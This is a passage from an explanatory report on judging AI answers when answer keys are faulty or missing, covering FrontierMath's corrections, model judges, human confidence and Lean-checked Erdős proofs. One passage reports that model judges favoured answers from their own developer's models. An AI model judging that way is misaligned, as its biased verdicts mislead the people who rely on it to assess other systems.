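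Wrong answer keys matter most when the model is strong. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and 10% of the keys are wrong regardless of whether the model is right. The wrong keys then make 90 right answers look wrong. Adding the 100 real errors gives 190 apparent errors, 47% of which are mistakes in the key. For a model that is right on only 200 questions, mistakes in the key account for 20 of 820 apparent errors, or about 2%.

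Most of the right answers that the answer key wrongly marks as errors have high vote shares, because right answers usually do. The next table uses the assumption from an earlier example that 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones have a vote share of at least 0.8.

| | Vote share at least 0.8 | Vote share below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that look wrong | 72 | 18 |
| Real errors | 20 | 80 |
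| Apparent errors caused by the key | 78% | 18% |

Of the 740 answers with a high vote share, 20 are wrong (3%), but 92 appear to be wrong (12%). The AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.66, although the model and its samples haven't changed.

If researchers define the hardest group by what models get wrong, questions with wrong answer keys collect there, as the grading mistakes did in Mehta's study. In this example, if none of the model's errors matches a wrong key, the 190 questions it seems to miss include all 100 with wrong keys. More than half of the "hard" group would then have a wrong key, compared with a tenth of the whole test.

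### The correction of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found many such faults in its own benchmark, FrontierMath, which contains several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. When Epoch AI wrote *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third.

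After people reviewed the problems, the final figure was even higher. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 12, 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of problems. The table shows the changes in the hardest tier and in the rest of the benchmark.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

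The hardest tier didn't have a higher error rate than the others. But Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in that tier, compared with 5 of 128 in the other tiers, perhaps because harder problems are harder to repair. The published counts don't separate wrong answers from badly worded problems.

The corrections seem to have turned many apparent errors into right answers. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an account of the update by the consultancy Digital Applied, relays Epoch AI's finding that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. It lists GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the original Tier 4 and 72.5% on the corrected one. That is about 12 to 14 more problems solved, but Epoch AI corrected only 12 in the tier. Even if every correction had gained the model a right answer, the corrections would barely account for the increase, so other differences between the two tests probably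 contributed.

High agreement on an answer that differs from the key is a good reason to check the key. In the invented example, reviewing the 92 apparent errors with high vote shares would uncover about 74 of the 100 wrong keys. Of these, 72 make right answers look wrong, and about 2 are on questions the model also got wrong. But this review can't find a wrong key that matches the model's wrong answer. If researchers correct keys only where a model disagrees with them, they will make both the model and its agreement look more reliable than they are. A fair test of vote share needs an audit that also covers questions the model seemed to get right.

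### Evaluators who know no more than the model

When there is no answer key, a user can ask another model to judge the answer. Krumdick and colleagues tested this on 160 business and finance questions written by professionals, and experts marked 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the study, model judges without a reference answer agreed with the experts mainly on questions that the judges could answer themselves. These judges are therefore least useful on questions they cannot answer, which is where a user most needs an independent opinion.

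*UQ* contains an extreme case. When Nie and colleagues simply asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether each answer to a sample of HLE questions was correct, it approved 91% of the right answers. But only 13% of the answers it approved were right, the same proportion as among all the answers, so its approval was practically no evidence that an answer was right.

Nie and colleagues are more hopeful because they think checking an answer may be easier than finding one. In one of their tests, o3 answered only about 20% of HLE questions correctly but judged 65% of other models' answers correctly. This comparison makes judging look easier than it is, because when most answers are wrong, a judge can usually be right by rejecting them all. In their main test, where 13% of the answers were right, such a judge would have been correct 87% of the time, more often than any of the methods they tried. Their three-stage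 screening is stronger evidence for their view. It raised the share of right answers from 13% to 31%, and to 40% when two models had to approve, though most approved answers were still wrong.

Judges also favoured answers from their own developer's models. When a user has one model check another from the same family, their agreement may therefore reflect their similarity. Models from different developers also share wrong answers, so the concern applies to them too.

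People's confidence has a similar weakness. The psychologist Asher Koriat gave people two-choice general-knowledge questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. On most questions, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly, but on questions that most people got wrong, they were less confident. People were more confident in an answer when more of the other participants had chosen it, even though they did not know what the others had chosen.

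Koriat proposed that confidence works somewhat like vote share. In his account, a person considers several clues from a pool that people largely share, and feels confident when most of those clues support the same answer. If the shared clues are misleading, a person can feel sure of a wrong answer, and most other people will choose it too. Asking more people, or asking them how sure they are, would then confirm the mistake.

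### Questions that someone answers later

Researchers can get past the limits of today's evaluators by recording a model's vote shares on unsolved questions now and scoring its answers once someone solves the questions. Nie and colleagues post candidate answers on a public website where experts can review them, and watch for answers that the original askers accept on Stack Exchange.

The questions that get answers first will probably be easier or more popular than the rest, so results on them may be too favourable. Screening adds another bias if reviewers look only at answers that a judge has approved, because they miss any correct answers the judge rejected. A published solution can also enter the training data of later models, so the samples have to come from a model trained before the solution appeared.

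### Answers withheld from evaluators

A quicker method is to test evaluators on questions that they can't answer but a few other people can. The way GPQA Diamond's questions were selected makes this possible. The First Proof project did something similar with research mathematics, collecting problems that mathematicians had solved in their own work but never published. In its second round, four AI systems submitted 39 proofs, and 7 of the 10 problems had at least one proof that passed.

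Grading a proof can be hard even for someone who knows a different solution. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that First Proof used thirty expert referees, with two or three for each submission. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that graders met for two days to do work that takes half a year or more for a typical proof. They accepted proofs with minor flaws that seemed easy to fix, and some submissions were borderline.

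### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes replace the human evaluator. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that software can check step by step. Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, used it for *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Paul Erdős posed most of them, and Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest. To resolve one, a model has to submit a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation.

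Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. The next table covers every conjecture that GPT-6 Astra resolved in any attempt. The last column gives Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression of how many of the arguments really differ.

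| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Different arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |

These are counts of verified proofs, and Adamczewski and Bloom publish no vote shares. Proofs have no short final answer to compare across samples. GPT-6 Astra's four proofs of conjecture 126 were all correct but established results of different strength, so comparing their texts would have shown disagreement. Counting how many attempts proved the conjecture and how many disproved it would add nothing, because valid proofs of the same statement can't reach opposite conclusions.

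Once a computer has checked a proof, it doesn't matter how often the model found it. The single successful attempt on conjecture 548 is as valid as the six on conjecture 74. A rule that accepted only results found by most attempts would have rejected the proofs of conjectures 548 and 571.

Conjecture 1 also shows why expert opinion is a poor substitute for proof. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* members is at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*, but GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists. Its result on conjecture 74 also contradicted what Erdős and his co-authors had expected. A model that had learned their expectations from the literature might have endorsed both conjectures in nearly every sample.

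Proof-checking software verifies that a proof fits the formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI wrote 18 of the 68 formal statements, and although these had passed an initial review, errors were still possible. Translating a proof into Lean can also take enormous work. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model may therefore fail even when it has a valid argument, because it can't write that argument in Lean.

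Some open problems ask for a specific object, such as a graph with certain properties, which a program can test directly. Epoch AI has a separate collection of these, but estimates that 10% to 40% may have no solution of the required form. In July 2026 it removed two problems because the programs that check their answers might have rejected correct solutions. A mathematician also has to confirm a solution before it counts towards the headline results, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

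Researchers could use the Erdős conjectures to test vote share on questions that nobody could answer when the model was trained. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The models Epoch AI had tested were trained on data from June or earlier, before any of these solutions existed. Researchers could ask one of these models 50 times whether each of the 17 statements is true, then compare its vote shares with the proven results.

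Seventeen questions are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. Even if the model were unanimous on all of them and right on 14, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 57% to 96%. These 17 are also the problems that someone solved within three months, so good results on them might not extend to the other 51.
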